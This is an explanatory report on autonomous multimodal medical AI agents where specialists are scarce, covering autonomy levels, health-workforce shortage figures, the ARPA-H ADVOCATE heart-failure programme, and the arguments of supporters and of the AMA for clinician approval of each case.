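# Autonomous multimodal medical agents where specialists are scarce: the case for them, their safety, and what they would have to prove

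## What these agents are and where specialists are missing

An autonomous medical agent is an AI system that takes clinical actions in several steps without a clinician approving each case. It may take a patient's history, order a test, read the result, and prescribe a drug or refer the patient to a hospital. It is multimodal if it can use several kinds of input, such as speech, photographs, scans, heart tracings and laboratory values. Most current designs use a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, connected to patient records and other medical programs.

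Much of the argument over these systems concerns places with few specialists or none. Supporters say that an agent acting alone there would mostly replace late care or no care. Opponents want a clinician to decide every case, wherever the patient lives. A third group would give agents authority one task at a time, as evidence for each task comes in. Few of these systems have reached ordinary practice so far. In *Clinical AI agents*, a short review from November, Ardic (2026) found mainly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual papers, and few prospective studies of agents in routine care.

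### One patient through the loop

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman comes to a rural clinic with a fever and a cough. The clinic has a nurse, an X-ray machine and a small laboratory, but no doctor. An agent running on a tablet takes her history by voice, in her own language, and records that she is on warfarin, which slows blood clotting. It orders a chest X-ray and a blood count. The X-ray shows a shadow low in the left lung, and her white cell count is high. The agent diagnoses pneumonia mild enough to treat at home.

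Before it prescribes, it runs her medicines through a drug-interaction checker, which flags that several common antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin and can cause bleeding. The agent picks an antibiotic with a weaker interaction, orders a clotting test for later in the week, and enters the prescription in the clinic's record system. Two days later it messages her to ask about the fever. If she reports shortness of breath, it hands her case to a doctor at the district hospital, a step known as escalation.

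The agent is autonomous because no doctor would ever have looked at her case if she had recovered at home. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, similarly defines an autonomous system as one that analyses a particular patient's data without a clinician's input at the time, and with no mandatory human review before clinical action is taken on its output. The definition excludes any system for which a qualified clinician reviews and takes responsibility for every output.

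*Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model working in a cycle. The model receives an observation, chooses a next step, carries it out, and receives the result as a new observation. A working memory holds what has happened so far, and the cycle runs until the system reaches its goal, hits a critical error or uses up its budget of time or computing. Nobody has written the order of steps in advance, so the warfarin in the woman's history could change what the agent did an hour later. The review advises developers to avoid that freedom when they can. It recommends a fixed workflow, in which the model makes choices only at set points, for tasks where the steps are known and control matters, as they are in much of radiology.

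A language model computes with lists of numbers, so the agent's software must convert speech, images and blood counts into that form. It cuts text into short fragments and turns each fragment into a list. For images, an encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of the same form. Developers train the system on images paired with written descriptions until a white patch low in the left lung yields numbers that the model can connect with the words "left lower lobe" and "consolidation", the radiologist's term for lung tissue that has filled with fluid. Bluethgen and colleagues call this link visual grounding. Speech passes through a transcriber or its own encoder, and laboratory values can enter as plain text with their units. The model receives all the inputs in one sequence, so a high white-cell count can change how it describes the patch in the lung. *A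 comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reviews more than 200 studies, lists reliable fusion of the different inputs among the open problems.

The language model can have another program read the X-ray by writing a short structured request that names the program and supplies the inputs. The surrounding software runs that program and adds the answer to the sequence. Some of these programs, called tools, fetch knowledge, such as the current treatment guideline. Others do work at which language models are weak, such as calculating a dose or measuring a lung nodule. The tools that matter most for safety change something outside the model, by placing an order, booking an appointment or sending a message. Without those tools, a model with the same medical ability can only give advice.

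### Chatbots, alerts and image readers

A chatbot answers questions and leaves any action to the patient or doctor. Conventional decision support runs inside a hospital's record system and applies rules that experts wrote, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders drug B for a patient who takes drug A. A single-purpose image reader takes one kind of image and returns one kind of answer, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows tuberculosis. It may do this as well as an experienced radiologist, but it does not take into account the patient's medications, such as warfarin, and cannot order a second test.

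Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, illustrate the difference with the instruction to "optimize anticoagulation for this patient". An agent can retrieve the guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule, which used to take several programs or a person moving between them. Their agent stops at the recommendation. *From Prediction to Agency* (2026) covers systems that also act, by ordering laboratory tests, starting a reconciliation of the patient's medicines or updating the record. It argues that the usual ways of building trust in medical AI do not cover a system that has already acted on its output, because they check only whether the output is right and whether the stated confidence matches it.

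Vendors and researchers use the word "agent" loosely, and much of what they call an agent would not count as autonomous. Dinc and Ardic use it only for support with limited autonomy, in which a clinician explicitly approves high-impact decisions. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, found that the agents in use were tightly bounded assistants, with judgement and intervention left to people. "We don't like autonomy here," one participant said. Another knew of only one system based on a language model that was approved as a medical device in the European Union, a question-answering tool under direct clinician oversight. More ambitious designs exist. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) tested one of them, Doctronic, as a stand-alone doctor for online urgent care.

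### Five levels of clinical autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) proposes a five-level scale that makes these distinctions more exact. The levels are given here with an example of each.

| Level | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supply information | Display the current guideline for pneumonia |
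| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend something for this patient | Warn a doctor that an antibiotic interacts with warfarin |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that a clinician must release | Draft a prescription and hold it for signature |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits, with no approval of the individual case | Send a patient a reply that no clinician has read |
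| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt the plan | Adjust a patient's heart-failure drugs month after month |

Software already exists at A2 and in parts of A3. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) surveys "copilots" that read the chart, draft orders and referrals, and pause for a clinician's sign-off. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for hospital leaders, describes inbox tools that draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them. Long-term care of a chronic disease would belong to A4, and the US agent programme ADVOCATE has taken on one such disease, heart failure.

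A level describes a task and its action within a particular workflow, not a product, so one product can work at several levels. The agent in the rural clinic could work at A1 when it reads the film, if the nurse decides what to do about it, at A2 when it drafts the antibiotic prescription for a distant doctor to sign, and at A3 when it books the follow-up test. Ability is also separate from level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* notes that a highly capable system may hold very little authority if a clinician must approve each step. Hospitals can put this into practice by dividing the workflow into pieces. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* gives a procedure for assigning each piece its own tier according to the clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, how urgent the decision is, and how much it depends on a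 physician's knowledge of the context.

Other scales classify whole systems, which makes them harder to apply. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses three levels, the top one covering everything from checking scan quality to scheduling the follow-up "with minimal human oversight". Two hospitals could easily disagree about what counts as minimal. Liu and Liu's scale depends on whether a clinician authorised this action for this patient before it took effect, which an inspector could check.

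The answer changes between A2 and A3, which Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary. Crossing it is the step in dispute, since few people object to software that displays a guideline or drafts an order. A clinician still has to approve a prescription at A2, but at A3 the first person in a position to notice a wrong one may be the pharmacist or the patient. Liu and Liu do not treat higher levels as progress in themselves, and they say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

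The boundary is also easier to define than to maintain in a busy clinic. Approval at A2 has to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, and a doctor who clears two hundred drafts in an hour is hardly giving that kind of approval. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* warns that review can be missing "by design or by default", and describes systems whose outputs staff may act on without any required check, typically because of workflow pressure or poor infrastructure. A clinic with nobody free to review outputs can therefore move from A2 to A3 without anyone deciding that it should.

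### How large the shortage is

The World Health Organization (WHO) expects a global shortage of 11 million health workers in 2030. Its 2016 strategy projected a shortage of 18 million, and by 2022 the projection had fallen to 10 million. It then rose because progress slowed, according to WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*. CNA's *WHO flags growing health workforce gap as workers and patients age* (2026) reports that a quarter of the world's doctors are due to retire within a decade.

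Other estimates of the gap are much larger because they use different standards. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) estimates that the world would need 7.1 million more doctors and 23.9 million more nurses and midwives to reach 80 out of 100 on an index of effective health coverage. With dentists and pharmacists, the total is about 34 million, three times WHO's number.

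The same study groups countries by an index of income, schooling and birth rates. The highest group has 33.7 doctors per 10,000 people and the lowest has 3.8. For pharmacists and their assistants the figures are 17.7 and 2.9, and for dentists and dental assistants 17.4 and 0.7. Community health workers, who have much shorter training than nurses, are more common in the lowest group, with 9.9 per 10,000 people compared with 0.4 in the highest. If a village starts using an agent, they are the people most likely to operate it.

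Specialists are scarcer still. In December 2022, high-income countries had about 93 radiologists per million people, while low-income countries had about one, with 794 radiologists for 697 million people. These International Atomic Energy Agency figures come from *How Many Radiologists Are There in the World?*, a page by the imaging company Collective Minds. A *Lancet Oncology* commission projects a worldwide shortage of about 725,000 radiologists by 2050, twice the number now working, according to Radiology Business' *'Cancer crisis'*. Africa and Asia account for more than nine-tenths of that shortage. The commission also expects a worldwide shortage of 154,000 radiation oncologists, who treat cancer with radiation.

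Training will not close such gaps soon. African governments face a projected shortfall of more than six million health professionals by 2035, according to Global Issues' *More health workers, stronger systems* (2026). In August their health ministers committed to adding three million, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *African countries commit to train and retain 3 million more health workers* (2026). Equipment is also scarce, which limits the scans available for an agent to interpret. Low- and middle-income countries have fewer than one CT scanner per million people, compared with almost 40 per million in rich countries.

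Rich countries are also short of specialists. In Britain, demand for complex imaging is growing about twice as fast as the radiology workforce, and departments spent a record £362 million in 2025 on outsourcing, locum doctors and similar stopgaps, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. European Union countries have between 51 and 270 radiologists per million people, according to *Current status of radiologist staffing, education and training*.

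These are national averages. Radiologists tend to cluster in large cities, so even in a country with a reasonable number of specialists, rural patients may be much worse off than the average suggests.

A country may have enough specialists but most of them in the capital, or it may have too few overall, and these shortages call for different remedies. In the first case, a clinic can send images to a radiologist over a network, so the alternative to an agent is a reading that arrives hours or days later. In a country with one radiologist per million people, neither a network nor spreading radiologists evenly would help much, so the case for an agent acting alone is strongest there. A claim that a region "lacks specialists" does not show which kind of shortage it has.

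### Sensitivity, specificity and the comparator

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a test or a reader separates the sick from the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. Suppose 1,000 people with a cough have a chest X-ray, 100 of them have pneumonia, and an agent reads the X-rays with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It finds 90 of the 100 cases and misses 10. It clears 810 of the 900 people without pneumonia and wrongly flags the other 90, so half of the 180 people it flags do not have pneumonia.

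That proportion depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 had pneumonia, the same agent, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would find 9 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so about one flag in twelve would be correct. A doctor using an advisory system can throw out many of the false alarms, but each one from an autonomous agent may lead to a prescription or a long journey to a hospital.

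Whether 90% is good enough depends on the care the patient would otherwise have had. In the first group, which had 100 cases of pneumonia, a radiologist reading the films remotely with 95% on both measures would find five more cases than the agent and wrongly flag 45 fewer people. The radiologist is therefore the better option, unless the reading arrives too late to be of use. If the alternative is no care at all, the agent finds 90 people who would have gone untreated, but another 90 people are treated unnecessarily.

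The harder comparison is with a nurse who has no one to read the X-ray and gives antibiotics to everyone with a cough and a fever. If all 1,000 patients have both symptoms, the nurse treats all 100 people with pneumonia and 900 without it. The agent would avoid treating 810 of those 900 but leave 10 people with pneumonia untreated. Which approach is better depends on how many of those 10 would come back in time to be treated.

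## The case for letting agents act alone where no specialist is available

The case for autonomous agents starts with what would happen to the patient without one. Its supporters include companies that build the agents, state officials in Utah, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research. Much of the case concerns chronic disease, which requires many small decisions about the same patient over years.

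### Late care or no care as the comparator

Supporters argue that an agent should be compared with the care patients get now, not with an ideal doctor. Pavelle and Oskowitz, founders of Doctronic, whose online doctor Hayat and colleagues tested, make this argument in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* (2026). They ask whether AI is "safer than what we have now", meaning a system in which patients go without medicine because they cannot renew a prescription in time. They write that the average American waits more than three weeks to see a primary care doctor and that 125,000 people a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed.

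An agent that makes mistakes could still do less harm than no care at all. A wrong prescription from an agent leaves a record, but nobody files an error report when a woman with no doctor has a stroke because nobody treated her high blood pressure. A regulator who counts only the recorded harm may reject an agent that would have saved lives overall.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the narrower question of whether Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah under a state-supervised trial, must first obtain each patient's full health record. It recommends encouraging this without requiring it, because much ordinary prescribing happens without the full record. Emergency doctors may rely on pharmacy data or the patient's memory. Doctors covering for a colleague often clear a queue of refill requests with little individual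 review, and in most states a pharmacist who cannot reach the prescriber may refill a drug based on the dispensing history alone. A strict rule would hold Doctronic to a standard that several existing services do not meet. It would also make access harder for people who have no regular doctor to supply a record, who by one estimate are 22% of Utah's adults.

The office also admits the comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor examines the patient, and a local pharmacist may have known her for years. Missing test results also matter most in chronic disease, the subject of the trial.

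The death toll is weaker evidence than Pavelle and Oskowitz suggest. The Utah office describes the 125,000 deaths as associated with every kind of failure to take medicines, and faster renewals would not help people who stop because of side effects or cost, or who forget. Doctronic also employs doctors who see patients by video in all 50 states, so many of its customers could see a doctor that way instead of using an agent. The argument that patients would otherwise get no care is strong only for those who could not get a video visit either, and anyone making it must first establish how many such patients there are.

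### Approval as a bottleneck

Supporters argue that having a specialist approve each of an agent's decisions, as a cautious health system might, recreates the shortage because specialists' working hours again limit how many patients get care. Pavelle and Oskowitz write that if a doctor must review every renewal of a statin, a common cholesterol drug, then "we've decided the physician shortage is permanent and acceptable".

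ARPA-H has built this argument into its heart-failure programme, ADVOCATE. One aim of the programme's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), is "to get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve a model's outputs before anything happens to the patient. The agency expects agents to have more impact if they are more autonomous, because the shortage of clinicians is worsening. It told applicants in *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that "more automation is preferred".

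A doctor's approval speed determines how tight the bottleneck is. At Counsel Health, an American company, AI interviews the patient and prepares a plan, which a doctor approves or rejects with one click. Its doctors see 15 to 20 or more patients an hour, according to Timmerman Report's *Can We Ride the GenAI Wave Without Getting Subsumed by It* (2026). A specialist who approved 20 cases an hour, eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would make 35,200 decisions annually. In a country with one radiologist per million people, about the average for low-income countries, 3.5% of the population could have one decision each. With 93 per million, the average for rich countries, there would be enough for more than three decisions per person.

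So the bottleneck argument is very strong for the poorest countries and much weaker for the United States, where most of its advocates work. Doctronic says that its video clinic, where AI does the interview and paperwork before a doctor sees the patient, runs six to seven times as efficiently as a traditional practice. A country with a reasonable number of doctors could treat many more patients this way and still require a doctor's approval.

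Supporters reply that when a doctor reviews twenty cases an hour, the signature may add delay and cost but little safety. This is a good objection to hurried approval, but it could equally be a reason to hire more reviewers.

### Care between visits

ARPA-H blames poor results in heart disease partly on "episodic, reactive, and inaccessible clinic visits". In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly or fills too poorly to supply the body, and fluid can build up in the legs and lungs. A patient may gain several pounds of fluid in a few days when her next appointment is six weeks away. An agent that receives her weight every morning could detect the change on a Saturday, ask whether she is short of breath when she lies down, and raise the dose of her water tablet or send her to hospital. ARPA-H's call for proposals asks for agents that can use readings from home devices and reach patients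 by phone call, text or app.

An agent could also speak to patients in their own languages, which a clinic with one visiting specialist can rarely do. This benefit is less certain than round-the-clock service, because language models usually work best in languages with a lot of written text to learn from. Many people in the places with the fewest doctors speak languages with less.

Chronic disease adds to the case, because much of its treatment consists of small changes. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) describes the standard treatment for heart failure, which uses four classes of drug. Clinicians introduce the drugs and raise the doses over months, checking kidney function, blood pressure and other results at each step. In major patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the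 classes.

Infrequent visits explain part of this. If each of the four drugs needs three dose increases, made one at a time, the patient needs twelve changes. A cardiologist who sees the patient every three months would take three years to make them, while an agent that made one every two weeks would take about six months.

The 1% figure comes from an announcement by Atman Health, one of the companies ARPA-H is paying. Patients in a registry usually have a clinician already. If they too are on low doses, then poor follow-up is a problem as well as lack of access, and agents might help patients in Boston as much as those in rural Nevada. Some patients are also on low doses because they cannot tolerate the full ones.

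The need for blood tests also limits what an agent can do alone. It can change a dose at any hour, but someone still has to draw the patient's blood to check whether the change was safe. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, says that one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium or a kidney injury.

### ADVOCATE

ADVOCATE is the largest attempt so far to turn these arguments into a product. Its programme manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, thought of it in August 2024 while advising the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. ARPA-H asked for proposals in January 2026 and had received nearly 300 outlines by the end of March, according to Forbes' *Why The Federal Government Wants Agentic AI To Treat Heart Failure* (2026). ARPA-H named the winning teams in September. The programme's budget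 is $62.7 million over four years, with up to $33.7 million in the first.

Warraich chose heart failure partly for regulatory reasons. "The FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor," he says in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, but it can authorise a technology that improves results for patients with a specific disease. He also wanted a use risky enough to fall clearly under the FDA's authority, so that the two agencies could set a precedent. The agent should be able to do what a cardiologist can do over the phone, such as judging whether a patient is in heart failure or increasing a drug's dose.

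ARPA-H's main evidence of need is that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. The figure comes from a study that Warraich co-wrote. The American College of Cardiology's *No Practicing Cardiologist in Nearly Half of US Counties* (2024) reports that 1,454 counties (46.3%) have none, including 86.2% of rural counties. Those counties have 22 million residents, only about one American in fifteen, and some of them live a short drive from a cardiologist in the next county. But residents of these counties tend to be poorer and to have more heart disease, and even a moderate distance may lead them to put off a visit.

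A patient's own doctor would "prescribe" the agent, which would then deal with the patient directly. According to the call for proposals, it could answer questions, suggest diagnoses and change appointments. It could also manage prescription orders and change existing prescriptions on its own for heart failure, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Each health system must decide which high-risk situations still need a clinician's approval. A second AI system would monitor the agent and could send a decision to a clinician.

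ARPA-H chose six teams:

| Team | Role | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Clinical agent | A language model talks with patients, and a separate set of fixed rules makes the clinical decisions |
| Tempus AI | Clinical agent | Add continuous monitoring and deeper clinical analysis to Olivia, its existing app for patients |
| UpDoc | Clinical agent | A language model handles conversation, and rules built by clinicians check each action before it takes effect |
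| Stanford University | Supervisory agent | Build the system that monitors the clinical agents |
| Duke University | Use in health systems | Test the agents in five health systems and at rural sites |
| Kaiser Permanente | Use in health systems | Test them in up to 21 medical centres, with a randomised trial of about 2,500 patients |

Pennic (2026) reports in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* that UpDoc's award is worth up to $9.2 million and that its partners are Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Kaiser Permanente will receive up to $16 million over three years.

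Neither Atman nor UpDoc lets the language model make the final clinical decision. Atman's rules include more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria, and the system records the reasoning behind each recommendation so that a cardiologist or regulator can inspect it. Supporters can therefore argue that this approach requires less trust than the phrase "AI doctor" implies, because the dose would come from rules that cardiologists can read, while the language model would interpret records and talk to the patient. The model could still pass the wrong facts to the rules, for example by misunderstanding what a patient said about dizziness.

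Not all the trials will test the agents where no specialist is available, which is the situation that justifies the programme. Kaiser plans to use the agents with "appropriate cardiologist oversight", and in its randomised trial the agent will assist patients and their treating physicians. That trial can show whether an agent improves care in a well-staffed system, but not whether it is safe in a county with no cardiologist. Duke's group comes closer to testing this, because its five health systems serve large rural populations and it includes rural clinics. Manesh Patel, who leads the group, describes AI in medicine as having "great promise but little proof" in Duke Clinical Research Institute's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*.

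ARPA-H, which runs the programme, estimates that success would save $28 billion a year among heart-failure patients alone, or roughly $3,600 for each of the about 7.7 million Americans with heart failure. It included no calculation in the announcement. In January it gave a figure of $55 billion a year for chronic cardiovascular disease, also without a calculation.

Savings on that scale would have to come mainly from preventing hospital stays. Spending could well rise at first. Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) describes a forecast by PitchBook, a financial research company, that AI will initially raise American medical spending by leading to more diagnoses and more demand for treatment. PitchBook puts the cumulative increase at $5.9 trillion by the late 2030s. That forecast is no more certain than ARPA-H's, but it includes the cost of treating the additional patients the agents find.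 Those patients may benefit even if the country saves nothing.

### A worked example

An example with illustrative numbers can test the argument. A district has 1,000 people at risk of eye disease, 50 of whom have a treatable disease. Of this population, 20% reaches an eye specialist, who makes no mistakes. An agent with a camera could reach 90%, with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and would refer everyone it flags.

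| | Specialist only | Agent first |
|---|---|---|
| People examined | 200 | 900 |
| People with the disease among them | 10 | 45 |
| Cases found | 10 | about 39 |
| Healthy people referred | 0 | about 86 |

The agent finds almost four times as many cases as the specialist, although it is less accurate. It misses about six people with the disease among those it examines, and five more never reach it, so about eleven cases go undetected, compared with 40 now. Nearly all of the gain comes from reaching more people. A perfectly accurate agent that reached the same 20% of people as the specialist would find ten cases, the same number as the specialist.

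However, the people whose disease the agent detects must still reach a specialist to be treated. The agent refers about 125 people, of whom 39 need treatment. If distance or cost keeps four-fifths of them from the specialist, as it does now, only about eight get treated, fewer than the ten the specialist finds today. This assumes that people wait for a referral instead of going directly to the specialist. The agent improves on the present system only if at least 26% of the people it correctly refers reach treatment. Lack of care is therefore the weakest justification for the agent in the places with the least care, unless the agent comes with transport, money or a visiting surgeon.

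Supporters reply that an agent can put the likeliest cases first in the queue. If the specialist has enough time for the 200 people she sees now, she can see all 125 referrals. If she has only 50 appointments and takes the referrals in random order, she will find about 16 of the 39 cases. With a perfect ranking, she would find all 39. A real agent would fall somewhere in between, depending on how well it can tell likely cases from doubtful ones among people it has already flagged.

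But sorting does not require much autonomy. At 20 photographs an hour, a remote specialist could check all 125 that were flagged in just over six hours and cancel many of the unnecessary journeys. Checking all 900 would take 45 hours. A health system might let the agent clear people on its own and have a human confirm each referral, but nobody would catch the six cases it wrongly cleared.

The other reply is that agents can treat. Heart failure suits this well because it is treated mostly with tablets. An agent could also prescribe drops for glaucoma, but a surgeon has to remove a cataract. False alarms do more harm when the agent treats patients itself. When it refers them, the specialist examines the 86 healthy people and sends them home. If it prescribed instead, all 86 would start treatment they did not need, more than twice the number of people treated correctly. With 99% specificity,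 the number would fall to about nine. An agent that is accurate enough to refer patients may therefore not be accurate enough to treat them.

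## The case for a clinician deciding every case

Some opponents would object to an autonomous agent even if it made no more mistakes than a doctor. The best known is the American Medical Association (AMA), the main organisation of American doctors. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and Utah's Medical Licensing Board have also objected to Utah's prescribing trial. The AMA has an interest in keeping doctors necessary and Doctronic has the opposite interest, so their motives are little help in deciding who is right.

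### What the AMA allows

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, states its position without qualification, though its written policies are less absolute. "Physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions," he told Nolan (2026) in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*.

The standing policy reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) calls for a "qualified human in the loop" of medical decisions, "with few exceptions". This person must be a licensed physician trained to provide the same service without AI. A nurse would not qualify, nor would a family doctor supervising an agent that reads scans she could not read herself. In a country with one radiologist per million people, hardly anyone could supervise such an agent.

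The policy leaves the exceptions undefined. It also requires only that the physician be able to intervene or override the output, not that they approve each action beforehand. A doctor who watched a list of an agent's prescriptions and could cancel any of them would arguably meet the wording, although the agent would be at A3, Liu and Liu's level for delegated action. The policy is stricter about records and messages, which AI may not produce on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review. This rules out inbox tools that send patients unreviewed replies in a doctor's name.

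In June 2026 the AMA's delegates voted to lobby for laws on AI in diagnosis, prescribing and care management. Under the policy, described in Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, such tools must be part of a physician-led team, work "at the direction of the treating physician", respect continuity of care, and have auditable data on safety and efficacy. The AMA said AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker".

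Some members wanted a flat prohibition. Tyroch had proposed a model law against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The June resolution instead set conditions and told the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous systems that perform clinical functions, according to *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). The AMA has ruled out physician licences for AI, as the title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* suggests.

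Working "at the direction of the treating physician" could also include some delegation. In ADVOCATE, a patient's doctor would prescribe the agent, which would then change doses itself, and a lawyer could argue that the doctor had directed it to. An agent cannot meet this condition for a patient who has no treating physician, so the AMA's policy, read literally, would give agents more freedom where there are doctors than where there are none.

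Its later documents are more open to change. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published in August, says that the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Physicians should help decide which work technology can safely support. In October the AMA issued a framework for agents that take on clinical functions. Such agents must have evidence behind them and keep performing well, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. Four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. The AMA followed this with a second framework on who should bear responsibility when clinical AI fails, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

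The AMA wants a physician in charge of the patient's care, but its policies do not clearly require one to approve every step. The AMA also asks which tasks agents may perform, which it would have little need to do if it rejected all delegated action.

### Teammates instead of doctors

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from Northwestern University, argues that medicine needs "AI teammates, not AI doctors". It starts with AMIE, a Google system that did better than primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures of a diagnostic conversation. AMIE did this over text, with unlimited time and no real patients, and it had no responsibility for what happened next.

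The commentary then describes a Stanford study of diagnostic systems made of several agents. One system used the best available agent for each subtask, including an agent that interpreted laboratory results with 85.5% accuracy. It reached the right diagnosis in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a system of weaker agents that worked together better. An agent for the woman with pneumonia could fail in the same way. One program might interpret her X-ray correctly and another might have data on every interaction with warfarin, but she would still be at risk if warfarin was missing from the list of her drugs that the second program received.

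The commentary's alternative is to give software the clerical work and let the doctor decide. In one survey, clinicians using a program that writes up consultations spent 43% less time on documentation. A Microsoft system takes minutes instead of hours to prepare material for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment.

This evidence does not quite support the conclusion. Both of the Stanford systems were automated, so the study shows that developers must test the whole system, not that a doctor would have done better. The commentary also cites research in which skilled clinicians became much less accurate with AI support because they deferred to it when their own judgment was right. That is at least as much a problem for teams of clinicians and AI as for autonomous agents. An opinion piece in *JAMA*, co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke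 Emanuel, argues instead that keeping humans in the loop may make results worse, and that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical work by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

A larger difficulty is that a team of clinician and AI needs a clinician. If a doctor spends two hours a day on notes, a tool that cuts that time by 43% gives her about 50 more minutes for patients, but it doesn't help a clinic with no doctor. Even a tool that made radiologists five times as productive would leave the poorest countries far behind the rich ones in radiology.

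The commentary does accept autonomy for low-risk, high-volume tasks. Its example is ChestLink, a program certified in Europe that reports 36.4% of normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. If 700 of 1,000 X-rays are normal, ChestLink would clear about 255 and leave 745 for a radiologist. A hospital with radiologists would have about a quarter fewer X-rays to read, but a clinic without one would still have nobody to read the remaining 745, including those of nearly all the patients who are ill.

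### Judgement and the record

Whyte argues that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as the right answer. A doctor may learn things that are often missing from the record. A patient may look pale or be halving her tablets to save money, and an 85-year-old may prefer a higher risk of stroke to another drug that needs regular blood tests.

LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians at the June meeting, said that renewals for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression are "not merely administrative transactions". Another speaker, Avani Patel, described a program that diagnosed diabetes after mistaking a patient's haemoglobin result of 11.2 for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. An HbA1c of 11.2% means badly controlled diabetes. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and a level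 of 11.2 suggests mild anaemia at most. An agent acting alone might have started treatment for a disease the patient did not have.

Patel heard the story from another delegate, and a simple unit check should catch that mistake. Missing context is harder to fix. An agent can ask about money and preferences, and a nurse can take a pulse or listen to the lungs, but somebody first has to realise that the question or examination is needed.

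The argument is strongest when an agent would replace a doctor who meets the patient. It is much weaker for remote approval, because the remote doctor sees the same record as the agent and did not interview the patient. Counsel Health's doctors have at most about four minutes for each patient. That may be enough to catch a wrong dose, but probably not to learn that a patient is halving her tablets.

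Whyte also warns that a small error rate can do harm at scale. Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, which leaves 80 mismatches in every 10,000 renewals. Some of those may be the clinicians' mistakes, so the figure cannot show whether the system or the clinicians are safer.

### A duty to the patient

A doctor must put the patient's interests ahead of her employer's and answer for her decisions to a licensing board that can end her career. She could refuse if her employer told her to approve more renewals to bring in money, but an agent, which has no career to lose, would approve more if its owner changed its settings. Philip Bernard of the Texas Medical Association told Pierce that replacing physicians' decisions with those of autonomous agents would mean "the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship".

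Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI. Insurance can compensate an injured patient, but it does not mean that any person had taken on her care. Who is legally responsible for the injury is a separate question.

A named professional could still be answerable without approving each case. Many hospital laboratories release routine blood results automatically, and a laboratory director answers for all of them. A doctor could similarly set an agent's limits, monitor its results, handle complaints and be able to switch it off. She would not know the patients, which would be a real loss to anyone who now has a family doctor, but someone who has never had a doctor would lose nothing and would gain a person to hold to account. The duty argument therefore rules out an agent overseen only by its vendor, but it does not obviously require a doctor to approve every prescription.

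### What a routine visit turns up

A woman who comes in to renew her blood-pressure tablets may mention on her way out that she gets breathless on the stairs. Her doctor may notice that she has lost weight, or see a bruise she does not explain. Whyte says that even routine care requires the ability to recognise "when something isn't routine at all". A renewal agent asks about the drug, its side effects and the conditions that would make it unsafe, so it could easily miss a problem that is not on its list and that the patient does not think to raise.

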